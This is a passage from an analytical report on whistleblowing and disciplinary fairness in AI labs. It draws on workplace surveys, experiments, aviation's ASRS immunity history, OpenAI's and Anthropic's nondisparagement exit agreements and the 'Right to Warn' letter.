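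This is weak evidence that a hospital should care more about whether people treat each other with respect than about whether its procedures are fair, because ratings of procedural and interpersonal justice correlated at 0.85. Very few employees thought that the hospital had fair procedures but treated people disrespectfully, or the reverse, so the analysis had little data for separating their effects. Chen accepts that fair procedures may matter as well.

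The wording of the questions also limits what a lab can conclude from this thesis. Some of the interpersonal items were about whether colleagues treated one another with dignity, so a high score might reflect a friendly ward rather than fair management. The informational items covered how visible managers were and how many forums they held, but not whether they gave honest reasons for decisions. The thesis therefore doesn't show that courteous managers would make up for a one-sided investigation, or that staff don't care about explanations.

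Managers at the hospital rated most aspects of its procedures higher than other staff did. They were also more comfortable reporting unsafe practices than nurses and allied health professionals were. Only 21 of the 652 respondents were managers, so their answers are unlikely to have produced the main result. Still, the gap suggests that executives may misjudge a reporting system if they go by how safe they would feel using it themselves.

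Saying you would report a concern is also easier than reporting it. A nurse can honestly tell a researcher that she would report an unsafe practice, and then say nothing when the person responsible is a senior surgeon she works with every day. Records of actual reports avoid that problem, but a low count can mean either that a hospital is safe or that its staff keep quiet. Chen cites a study of 148 English hospitals in which higher reporting rates went with better staff ratings of safety culture. A rise in internal reports after a lab reforms its disciplinary process might therefore be a good sign, even though the numbers would look worse.

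### People who used company hotlines

The surveys described so far asked employees in general, but the Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice* surveyed 612 people at five companies who had reported something to a hotline. Tyler was one of the academic contributors. Hotline staff asked callers whether they would take part, and researchers contacted the willing ones after the company had closed their cases.

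Ethics officials dismissed 38% of the callers' reports as unsubstantiated and passed another 29% to the human resources or legal department. Even so, half of the callers felt the company had treated them fairly. About two-thirds were generally unwilling to accept the outcome. Of those, 39% said they would press the issue further inside the company, and 31%, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, said they would consider going outside it.

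The researchers then compared how strongly different factors predicted acceptance, using coefficients on a common scale. The coefficient was 0.49 for the perceived fairness of the process, 0.35 for the perceived favourability of the outcome, and −0.01, or practically zero, for whether investigators had substantiated the report. Forty-five percent of callers knew nothing about the outcome of their case. Among them, the coefficient for fairness (0.51) was about twice that for favourability (0.25).

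This is encouraging for labs, which often can't tell an employee what happened to the colleague she reported. In the survey, the best predictor of whether callers saw the process as fair was the quality of the company's decision-making, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether the company had applied its rules consistently. The measure also covered neutrality and the use of facts, so the separate contribution of consistency is unknown.

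However, the Ethics Resource Center's measure of acceptance makes its main result hard to use. The measure combined six questions, including whether callers were pleased with how the company had handled the report, whether they would report a similar issue again, and whether they would try to take the dispute outside the company. The first question nearly repeats the one about fairness, so some of the relationship between fairness and acceptance is automatic. The combined score also doesn't distinguish silence from external disclosure, because it would be lowered both by a caller who had decided never to report anything again and by one who was about to call a regulator.

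The callers were also unlike AI researchers. More than half earned under $20,000 a year, and 38% were 25 or younger. Only 13% of those who first showed interest answered the questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that unhappy callers were more likely to answer. Their complaints concerned personnel decisions, pay and leave, conflicts with colleagues, and violence, harassment or discrimination. In the last group, the outcome mattered slightly more than the process, perhaps because a fair hearing is little comfort to someone who still has to work beside a harasser. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may likewise find little comfort in a fair hearing if the release date stays the same.

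A lab should also not necessarily want her to accept the decision. The Center's researchers count it as a success when callers keep their concerns inside the company, which makes sense for a dispute over holiday pay. But suppose Tarn's investigators listen politely to the engineer who found the altered test record, explain their reasoning, and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. If the fair process persuades her to drop the matter, the record stays false. Fair procedures make people more willing to accept wrong decisions as well as right ones, so their value for safety depends on the quality of the investigations.

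### Well-known whistleblowers

Surveys of current employees miss most of the people who took a concern outside and lost their jobs over it. Beri and Baker (2026) studied such people in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reviewing interviews, news reports and academic sources.

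Fear of retaliation was a clear deterrent in 13 cases and clearly absent in 5, and the sources were unclear about the other 12. Beri and Baker therefore estimate that it was a deterrent in 43% to 83% of cases, depending on how the unclear ones are counted. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in 40% to 83%. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered it, most often as harassment or unjust dismissal.

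The two deterrents correspond to the two probabilities in the previous section's worked example, the chance of punishment and the chance that a report fixes the problem. Real whistleblowers thought about both, but everyone in the sample reported anyway, so we can't tell from the percentages how many people stayed quiet out of fear or doubt.

A study of whistleblowers alone can't show whether fear of retaliation deters reporting, because the same share of them may have been afraid either way. Suppose 1,000 employees at various companies each discover serious wrongdoing, 600 of them fear retaliation, and fear halves their reporting rate from 20% to 10%. There will be 80 unafraid whistleblowers and 60 frightened ones, so about 43% of the whistleblowers will have been afraid. If instead 430 of the 1,000 are afraid and fear has no effect on reporting, the share will also be 43%.

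The remedy is to study people who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker tried to record what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done, but the information was too limited and imprecise to publish. People who stay silent rarely leave a record of it, so a sample of 300 cases would have the same weakness.

Only 4 of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, and two later lost it. The low number is weak evidence that employees don't want anonymous channels, because an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous and so less likely to appear on a list of notable ones. Beri and Baker give this as one of the two best explanations for the low number, along with the severe stress that many whistleblowers were under when they decided. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were perfectly representative, 4 out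 of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 30%.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, half made their first report inside the organization and half outside it, but at least 25 made their last report to an outside body. At least ten people therefore began internally and later reported outside, as one would expect if the internal channels had failed them.

The lists exaggerate this pattern. When an employee reports a problem internally and the company fixes it, the public seldom hears about it, so the employee doesn't end up on a list of famous whistleblowers. A sample drawn from such lists would show people moving outside even if most internal reports succeeded. The researchers cite earlier work by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, which did not rely on famous cases and found the same movement towards independent recipients. The pattern is therefore probably real among people who keep pursuing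 a concern, but the 30 cases can't show what share of all reporters do so.

Beri and Baker did not include uneven enforcement among the motives and deterrents they recorded, so their data don't show how many of these people had watched their employer enforce its rules unevenly. They found signs of a moral motive in at least 26 cases and of a grudge in at least 10. Some of those grudges may have started with an unfair punishment or with someone else going unpunished.

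## Experiments and changes to reporting systems

Surveys can't easily show whether unfairness or misconduct came first. Researchers can get better evidence by treating two groups differently and comparing what they do next, or by following an organization before and after it changes its rules. The studies most relevant to enforcement examined changes in how a company explained a pay cut, whether people were thinking about fairness or loyalty, and whom a regulator could punish over a safety report.

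### A pay cut with and without an explanation

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) studied three American factories owned by a company that made small mechanical parts. To avoid layoffs after losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay at two of the plants by 15% for ten weeks. The third plant didn't depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay. Greenberg chose at random which of the two affected plants would get a full explanation of the pay cut.

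At that plant, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the staff, showing them charts of the company's cash flow and saying the cut applied to everyone, including the president. The president took questions for an hour and expressed regret with each answer. At the other plant, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

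Every week, people from headquarters checked the stock of tools and supplies without knowing what Greenberg expected to find. He measured theft as the percentage of stock that sales, waste and ordinary use could not account for.

| Plant | Staff at the start | Stock missing during the pay cut | Resignations during the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 64 | 5.7% | 1 |
| Brief announcement | 53 | 8.9% | 12 |
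| No pay cut | 66 | 3.7% | 0 |

The three plants had similar losses before the cut and after normal pay returned, so the extra theft was limited to the period of the cut. On a scale from 20 to 90, workers who heard only the brief announcement rated the fairness of their pay at about 57 before the cut and 40 during it. Those who got the full explanation barely changed their rating, from 61 to 60. Theft still rose at their plant, which suggests that some people stole because they were short of money, or that they felt worse about the cut than they admitted on the questionnaire.

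This study is much better evidence of cause than a survey, but only one factory got each kind of announcement, so the sample is effectively smaller than the 143 workers who completed questionnaires. Greenberg acknowledges that if workers at the second plant had always been more tolerant of theft, the pay cut alone might have led to more theft there. The two meetings also differed in length, detail, how sorry the speaker seemed and the speaker's rank, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

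Both plants cut everyone's pay by the same percentage, so unequal cuts can't explain the difference between them. That counts against the idea that a lab only has to be equally strict with everyone. The evidence is imperfect, because only the president stressed that there would be no favouritism, and workers at the other plant may have suspected some. Stealing tools also made up for lost pay in a way that hiding a failed safety test would not. The resignations may matter more to a lab, because people who leave can no longer tell managers about failed tests. Nearly a quarter of the workers still at the second plant left within ten weeks.

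### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague can be fair to everyone else and still feel like a betrayal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether people become more willing to report wrongdoing when they put fairness first. Its participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

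In one experiment, 142 people wrote three short essays arguing either that it is more important to be just than loyal or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who argued for justice averaged 4.98 and those who argued for loyalty averaged 4.47. The researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the questions as two separate studies so participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. The averages were 4.67 and 4.30, a slightly smaller gap.

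Most of the effect came from offences by people close to the participant. In the first of these experiments, the fairness group averaged 4.44 for reporting a family member and the loyalty group 3.56. For a stranger, the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Colleagues who have worked on the same model for two years are probably more like friends than strangers, so loyalty could be an obstacle to reporting inside a lab.

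Another experiment gave participants a chance to report someone. A new group of 157 wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then typed out the numbers from 1 to 30 in words. The researchers showed them a sloppy attempt at the same task, supposedly by the previous participant, and asked whether that person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. Willingness to report averaged 4.36 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group. About 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would be more willing to report than a randomly chosen person from the loyalty group.

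These experiments had no group that wrote about a neutral topic, so they can't show whether thinking about fairness encouraged reporting or thinking about loyalty discouraged it. The sloppy typist was also a stranger who could not retaliate. However, people gave similar reasons when they recalled real cases. Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people about a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. As reasons for their decision, those who reported rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty 4.72, while those who didn't report rated fairness 4.51 and loyalty 7.55. Some of them may have come up with a respectable motive afterwards.

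A bigger difficulty in applying this to enforcement is that the experiments changed how much people valued fairness, but not how fairly anyone had treated them. An engineer at Tarn who watches a vice president go unpunished might care more about fairness and report the next violation. She might equally decide that junior staff have to protect one another, and keep quiet about the colleague who altered the test record. The experiments on witnesses that Colquitt and Zipay review don't show which is more likely either, since they measured the wish to see an offender punished, which a person can have without reporting anybody. Waytz and colleagues add that people can be loyal to an organization or to society as well as to a friend, and that this wider loyalty can favour reporting.

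One way to ease the conflict is to soften the consequences of a report for the colleague it concerns. American aviation tried this in the 1970s.

### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and just missed the mountain. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

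The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, had already tried to collect reports of near misses. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a study of near collisions between 1968 and 1971 in which the FAA first promised immunity from punishment. After it withdrew the promise about a year later, reports fell dramatically and it abandoned the study. This is weaker evidence that people report only when they can't be punished than it first appears, because pilots and other participants also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data, which would have discouraged them too.

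In 1975 the FAA started a reporting programme, which most aviation organizations opposed and which produced little. A year later it handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), received about ten times as many reports. Eisenbraun says this increase seems to confirm that immunity was critical. But Reynard reports in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA's programme had also offered a waiver of punishment. Immunity alone therefore can't explain the increase.

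In 1976, NASA staff also began reading the reports and removing the names, and the FAA learned who had sent a report only if it described a crime or an accident. The FAA also agreed to leave airline names and aircraft models out of the database. In return, organizations of pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft owners urged their members to take part.

Reynard, who directed NASA's ASRS, distinguishes two protections that people often lump together as immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA can't use a report as evidence against anyone. Under transactional immunity, it waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation from another source, such as a radar recording. Reynard thinks a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties but calls use immunity "essential". The aviation groups told Congress that the waiver was essential too. Each side had an interest in its answer,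 because NASA supplied the confidentiality and the FAA was waiving penalties for the groups' members.

### Narrowing the immunity

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep the confidentiality. He objected that pilots could escape punishment for violations that other people had seen. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 cases against airline pilots, and Bond said immunity had blocked another 116. He said at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

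Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, was not convinced. He replied that in about 28% of the halted cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the required 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. Neither man could show whether pilots had become more careless, because punishments can fall without violations rising.

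Until July 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Under a compromise that took effect that month, the waiver covered only people who filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation on record since the programme began. The FAA could also complete its investigation and formally find a violation, even where it imposed no penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms, which are similar. The violation must be inadvertent and can't involve a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person normally has ten days to file.

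The original waiver, unlike the new one, had largely removed the conflict between fairness and loyalty, because a controller who reported an incident also protected the pilot. The controllers' union had warned Congress that its members would hesitate to report fully if their reports could implicate colleagues, although NASA would still keep names from the FAA. The warning mattered because, by Bond's count, observers or other third parties had sent in six out of ten reports involving human error.

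The number of reports does not seem to have collapsed. ASRS received more than 5,000 a year before the change and, according to a NASA briefing, about 445 a month at the start of 1981, or some 5,300 a year. The next few figures in the briefing's chart fall to about 316, without explanation. The number of forms could also have stayed up while people reported fewer incidents, because each person now needed a separate report. Suppose each incident involves two pilots. If one pilot files after 40 of every 100 incidents, NASA receives 40 forms. If both pilots file, but after only 25 of every 100 incidents, it receives 50. Eisenbraun predicted something like this when he said that the total might hold steady while the character of the reports changed.

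ASRS intake grew from an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to another NASA briefing. The waiver didn't broaden in any major way after 1979, so it can't account for this 22-fold increase. Most people who file also don't seem to need the waiver. Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS, told General Aviation News (2012) that most reports did not involve a violation, and in the late 1970s only about 3% concerned FAA enforcement. Some people may still file just in case, because a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can't always tell whether the FAA will call it a violation.

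### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose Tarn's staff have 100 safety incidents in a year and report 10% of them, so managers see 10 reports. Tarn then reforms its disciplinary process, incidents fall to 60, and staff report 40% of them, so managers see 24 reports. Someone who measured danger by the number of reports would conclude that the company had become more than twice as dangerous, although incidents had fallen by 40%.

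Assuming that more reports are always good news would be just as risky, because reports can also increase when incidents do. Tarn would still receive 24 reports if incidents rose to 240 and staff kept reporting 10% of them.

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, according to NASA (2021), and 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports NASA's view that the surge was a good sign, and compares the 2023 numbers with those for 2020. But airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2023 total was slightly below the one for 2019. The return of normal air traffic could explain most of the increase even if pilots were no more willing to report than before.

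Totals can also hide changes in who is reporting. Air traffic controllers sent in 44.5% of the early ASRS reports, but their share had dropped to about 1% before they got their own voluntary programme, even as the total number of reports grew over those decades. Their share then rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of that rise may be administrative, because ASRS started processing copies of the new programme's reports in November 2009.

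People also have different reasons for filing or not filing. The FAA cautions that some may file to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. It adds that others never file because they haven't heard of ASRS or don't think the incident was serious. NASA also warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample of what goes wrong.

An independent count of incidents would solve the problem, but ASRS can't produce one from its own files because its rules prohibit analysts from checking a report with anyone other than the person who sent it. A lab is better placed because it could rerun a random sample of old safety tests, note which original results were wrong, and see what share of those errors anyone had reported. If that share rose after a change in disciplinary policy, the lab would have better evidence of improved reporting than an increase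 in hotline reports could provide. Reruns would still miss some problems, such as a test that was too easy.

### Consistency, leniency or confidentiality

The FAA's reforms often changed several things at once, but not always the same things, so comparing them helps separate the effects of leniency from those of confidentiality.

| Programme | Waiver of penalties | Who handled the reports | What happened to reports |
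|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision study, 1968–71 | Offered, then withdrawn after about a year | FAA | Fell dramatically |
| FAA programme, 1975 | Offered | FAA | Stayed low |
| ASRS, from April 1976 | Offered to everyone in a reported incident | NASA | Rose about tenfold |
| ASRS, from July 1979 | Limited to people who filed and had no earlier violation | NASA | Similar numbers at the start of 1981 |

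The change in 1976 is the best evidence for confidentiality. The waiver existed before and after it, but the move to NASA kept reporters' names from the people who could punish them. The near-collision study is the best evidence for leniency, but participants' distrust of the FAA weakens it. The 1979 change suggests that a system people already trust can keep working with a narrower waiver. Nobody has run ASRS without a waiver, so Reynard's belief that such a system could work is untested. The claims about the early fall and the tenfold rise come from people defending immunity in testimony to Congress.

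Confidentiality seems to have done more than leniency to encourage reporting. Trust may have mattered as much as either, though it is hard to separate from confidentiality. Bond's proposal would have kept pilots' reports confidential, but the president of the Air Line Pilots Association took it to mean that the FAA could use them to build cases. A pilot who believed this would have stopped reporting, even though it was wrong.

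None of these reforms tested consistency, and in one respect ASRS made punishment less equal. If two pilots make the same mistake and the FAA finds out about both, the one who filed a report can avoid a suspension that the other receives. Most of the industry accepted this, probably because the rule is public and any pilot can use it. People may therefore tolerate unequal penalties if the company states the exception in advance and offers it to everyone. The vice president's exemption at Tarn was a different kind of exception, so pilots' acceptance of ASRS doesn't show how staff would react to it.

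### How far aviation resembles an AI lab

Two differences between pilots and AI researchers suggest that the same protections would produce fewer reports at a lab than in aviation. Pilots have a strong personal reason to care about safety because they are in the plane, whereas someone who misjudges an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon is unlikely to be the first person harmed. A pilot who drops 1,000 feet below the assigned altitude also knows that something went wrong, but two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model has failed a test.

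Pilots often use ASRS to admit their own mistakes. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of reports and notes that most reporters readily confess to theirs. A waiver suits such reports. At Tarn, it would help an engineer who had accidentally recorded a failed test as a pass and wanted to correct it. If its terms matched the FAA's, it would not cover deliberate violations, so it would not protect the vice president, who skipped the tests, or an engineer who broke the confidentiality rule to warn a regulator. An employee who reports someone else's violation needs protection from retaliation, and she has usually done nothing that requires a waiver.

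The FAA's waiver also binds only the FAA, which agrees not to fine pilots or suspend their licences. Staff at a lab are most likely to fear dismissal, which is the employer's decision. A closer model is the reporting programmes that individual airlines run under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union. NASA warns that staff in these programmes may hold back details because of legal liability, and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. NASA runs the rival system, so it isn't neutral, but the United crew's near miss supports its complaint that other companies never hear what one company learns through a closed system.

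An internal hotline at a lab is structured much like the FAA's 1975 programme, because the organization that collects the reports can also punish the people who send them. To copy the 1976 change, labs would need an outside body that staff trusted and that had no power over their careers. They would also need an equivalent of the pilots' and controllers' organizations, which negotiated the terms and then vouched for the result.

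Even an outside body would find it harder to keep reports from AI labs confidential than NASA does with reports from pilots. NASA can delete the pilot's name, airline and aircraft number, and thousands of other pilots could have written what remains. If only five people worked on a particular biosecurity test, an executive who reads a detailed report about it may guess who wrote it. The outside body could hold reports back until it had several similar ones, but that would delay a warning about a model due for release next week.

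NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists railways, health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the industries that have borrowed the ASRS model. Their borrowing it doesn't show that it worked. On a Society of Hospital Medicine blog, the physician Robert Wachter credits ASRS with a central part in aviation's safety record. He thinks hospitals did well to copy aviation's checklists and simulation training, but argues that they embraced its incident reporting too readily. Hospitals arguably have more in common with aviation than AI labs do, since both rely on trained professionals who can kill people by mistake.

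## Exit contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing pay they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. They also had to keep the promise secret. Many of the details are public because one employee refused to sign and the news site Vox obtained the contracts.

### How OpenAI's terms worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they held at the time as units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Vested equity usually belongs to the employee for good, but anyone who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims", which usually means a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Those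 who didn't sign lost their units and had to return any payments received on them since leaving.

The exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff repeated the 60-day condition, but the accompanying release lapsed after seven days. In return for keeping units that had already vested, the employee promised not to sue and agreed not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This nondisparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true criticism. The employee also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If OpenAI could prove that someone had broken the nondisparagement or secrecy promise, it could claim damages and take back the equity.

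OpenAI also controlled whether the units were worth anything in practice. Because it was a private company, staff could sell only in tender offers, which were sales that it organized or approved. The holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI company, set the price and chose who could take part. OpenAI could buy out former employees at what it considered fair market value, and could cancel the units of anyone it had removed because it judged their continued membership harmful to its interests. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned that he would be shut out of future sales.

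### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's signature

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build advanced AI responsibly. He told the company that he thought the exit terms were unethical and that he would not sign them. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had no particular revelation in mind but wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI later. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing secrets, so he was giving up the money only for the freedom to express opinions. He used that freedom in August, when he estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

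Vox revealed the terms in mid-May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published documents signed by executives. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the signatories included Altman, the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and a former head of human resources. Altman signed the holding company's agreement, dated 10 April 2023.

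Altman had said that he didn't know about the threat to equity, but the agreement he signed contained it. Either his denial was false or he had signed without learning how the agreement could affect his staff's pay, and employees had no way to tell which. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the nondisparagement clause, because the agreement is more than 50 pages long and its provision for cancelling units mentions only a release of claims.

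### Why an unused threat can still work

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but that doesn't show whether the threat worked. Everyone may have ignored it, or it may have frightened everyone into silence, leaving OpenAI with nobody to punish.

Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in units and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them over a critical blog post. Publishing the post would cost her $100,000 on average and earn her nothing. She can't easily check her estimate against other people's experience, because they have all promised not to discuss the terms.

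Former employees can still worry about their equity. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing" about what would happen to it. He nonetheless discussed the labs' commercial weaknesses with the reporter, and he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their equity.

Beth Barnes, who was head of research at METR, had signed the release when she left OpenAI. Replying to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, she wrote that it had probably never occurred to her that the company could take her equity, and that as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought other things did more to discourage criticism of labs, including ordinary confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts,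 and the labs' informal power. As an example of informal power, she described a lab becoming "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". A lab that did this to its critics would be enforcing its policies selectively, by viewpoint, and fear of that could silence someone who had never signed an exit contract. Barnes didn't name a case in which a lab had done it.

### Who was free to speak after the reversal

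OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision also barred OpenAI from disparaging the employee, and employees probably needed some bargaining power to get one. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been bound by the terms, guessed that the exception covered the group who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

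The reversal left OpenAI's control over tender offers in place. The company said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they now worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

People outside OpenAI doubted that it had released everyone from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. But one former employee replied that they had stayed quiet until OpenAI gave permission to mention the release, because the release email had not lifted the secrecy clause. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, was confident that the release was wide. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier sometimes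 had to ask to be released.

The wording of the emails also caused doubt. Some stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left OpenAI room to change its mind. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. According to Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI told a group of senators in July 2024 that it had voided the nondisparagement terms for all current and former employees, sent a follow-up message, and updated the relevant documents. Taken literally, "all" would include people with mutual agreements.

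Some people spoke out in the weeks after OpenAI dropped the clause, but others had started earlier. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, complained six days before the reversal that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The day before the reversal, according to Gizmodo, the former policy researcher Gretchen Krueger listed "policy enforcement" among the things that needed to improve. Krueger was not subject to the exit terms. Most of the people OpenAI released made no immediate public comment, although one would expect a burst of criticism if the clause had been the main thing keeping former staff quiet. They may have had no complaints, or felt that confidentiality still prevented them from explaining them, so their silence doesn't show how much criticism the clause had suppressed.

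### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used nondisparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, responded to an accusation on LessWrong by acknowledging that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June. He added that anyone who had signed a nondisparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

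McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to disclose it, and that the company had since released him from it.

The pressure to sign was much weaker at Anthropic, because severance is normally extra money, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay for work already done. But a secret clause misleads outsiders in both cases, because they can't tell whether a former employee who never criticizes the company is satisfied or has promised to keep quiet. Anthropic's assurance also depends on what counts as a safety concern. For example, a former employee who wanted to complain that executives escaped discipline might not be sure that the assurance covered this.

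### Consistent terms that were still unfair

OpenAI's exit terms do fairly well on consistency, the first of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. A company representative told one departing employee that failing to sign could affect anyone's equity, and the main known exception was the mutual agreements. The terms do badly on most of the other criteria. OpenAI controlled who could sell their units, despite its obvious interest in protecting its own reputation. Departing employees had no part in setting the terms and only a week to find a lawyer. Any dispute went to private arbitration. True criticism could breach the non-disparagement clause as easily as false criticism.

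The terms were also poor on informational justice, because someone who had read the holding company's agreement would have expected to be asked for a promise not to sue, but was asked to promise not to criticize. For distributive justice, the natural comparison is with people leaving other technology companies. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take vested equity "egregious and unusual".

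The episode also shows that OpenAI's rules differed in the penalties they carried. A former employee who criticized the company faced a specific and possibly ruinous penalty, whereas even its 2025 safety framework specifies no penalty for violating it.

The effect of the exit terms on internal reporting is harder to determine. The clause restricted what former employees told outsiders. Many current employees didn't know about it until May 2024, so it could hardly have frightened them before then. If it made them less willing to raise concerns with managers, it probably did so after they found out, by reducing their trust in the company. Nobody has published figures on internal reports from before and after the story broke.

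### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that lab staff are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked advanced AI companies for four commitments:

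1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested pay.
2. Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
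4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The only current lab employee to give a name was Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about. OpenAI's promise about vested equity evidently hadn't made the four current employees comfortable signing openly, which isn't surprising, because the company could still fire them. But people who sign such a letter are likely to be unusually worried, so we can't tell from their anonymity how common the fear was among their colleagues.

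In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board-level safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It had introduced the hotline that March. A company hotline meets only part of the second request, which also covers regulators and an independent organization.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the spirit of the letter was sensible but objected strongly to letting safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgment. He argued that such disclosures could be dangerous even when people meant well. He also thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later go public.

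Achiam's first point is strong for some information. An engineer who published the details of a weak safeguard against biological weapons would help the people she was worried about. The point is much weaker when someone discloses only that a lab skipped a test. The signatories did agree that people should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but they didn't explain who decides whether it is adequate or has failed. His second point matters for internal reporting too, because researchers who are kept out of meetings will notice fewer problems.

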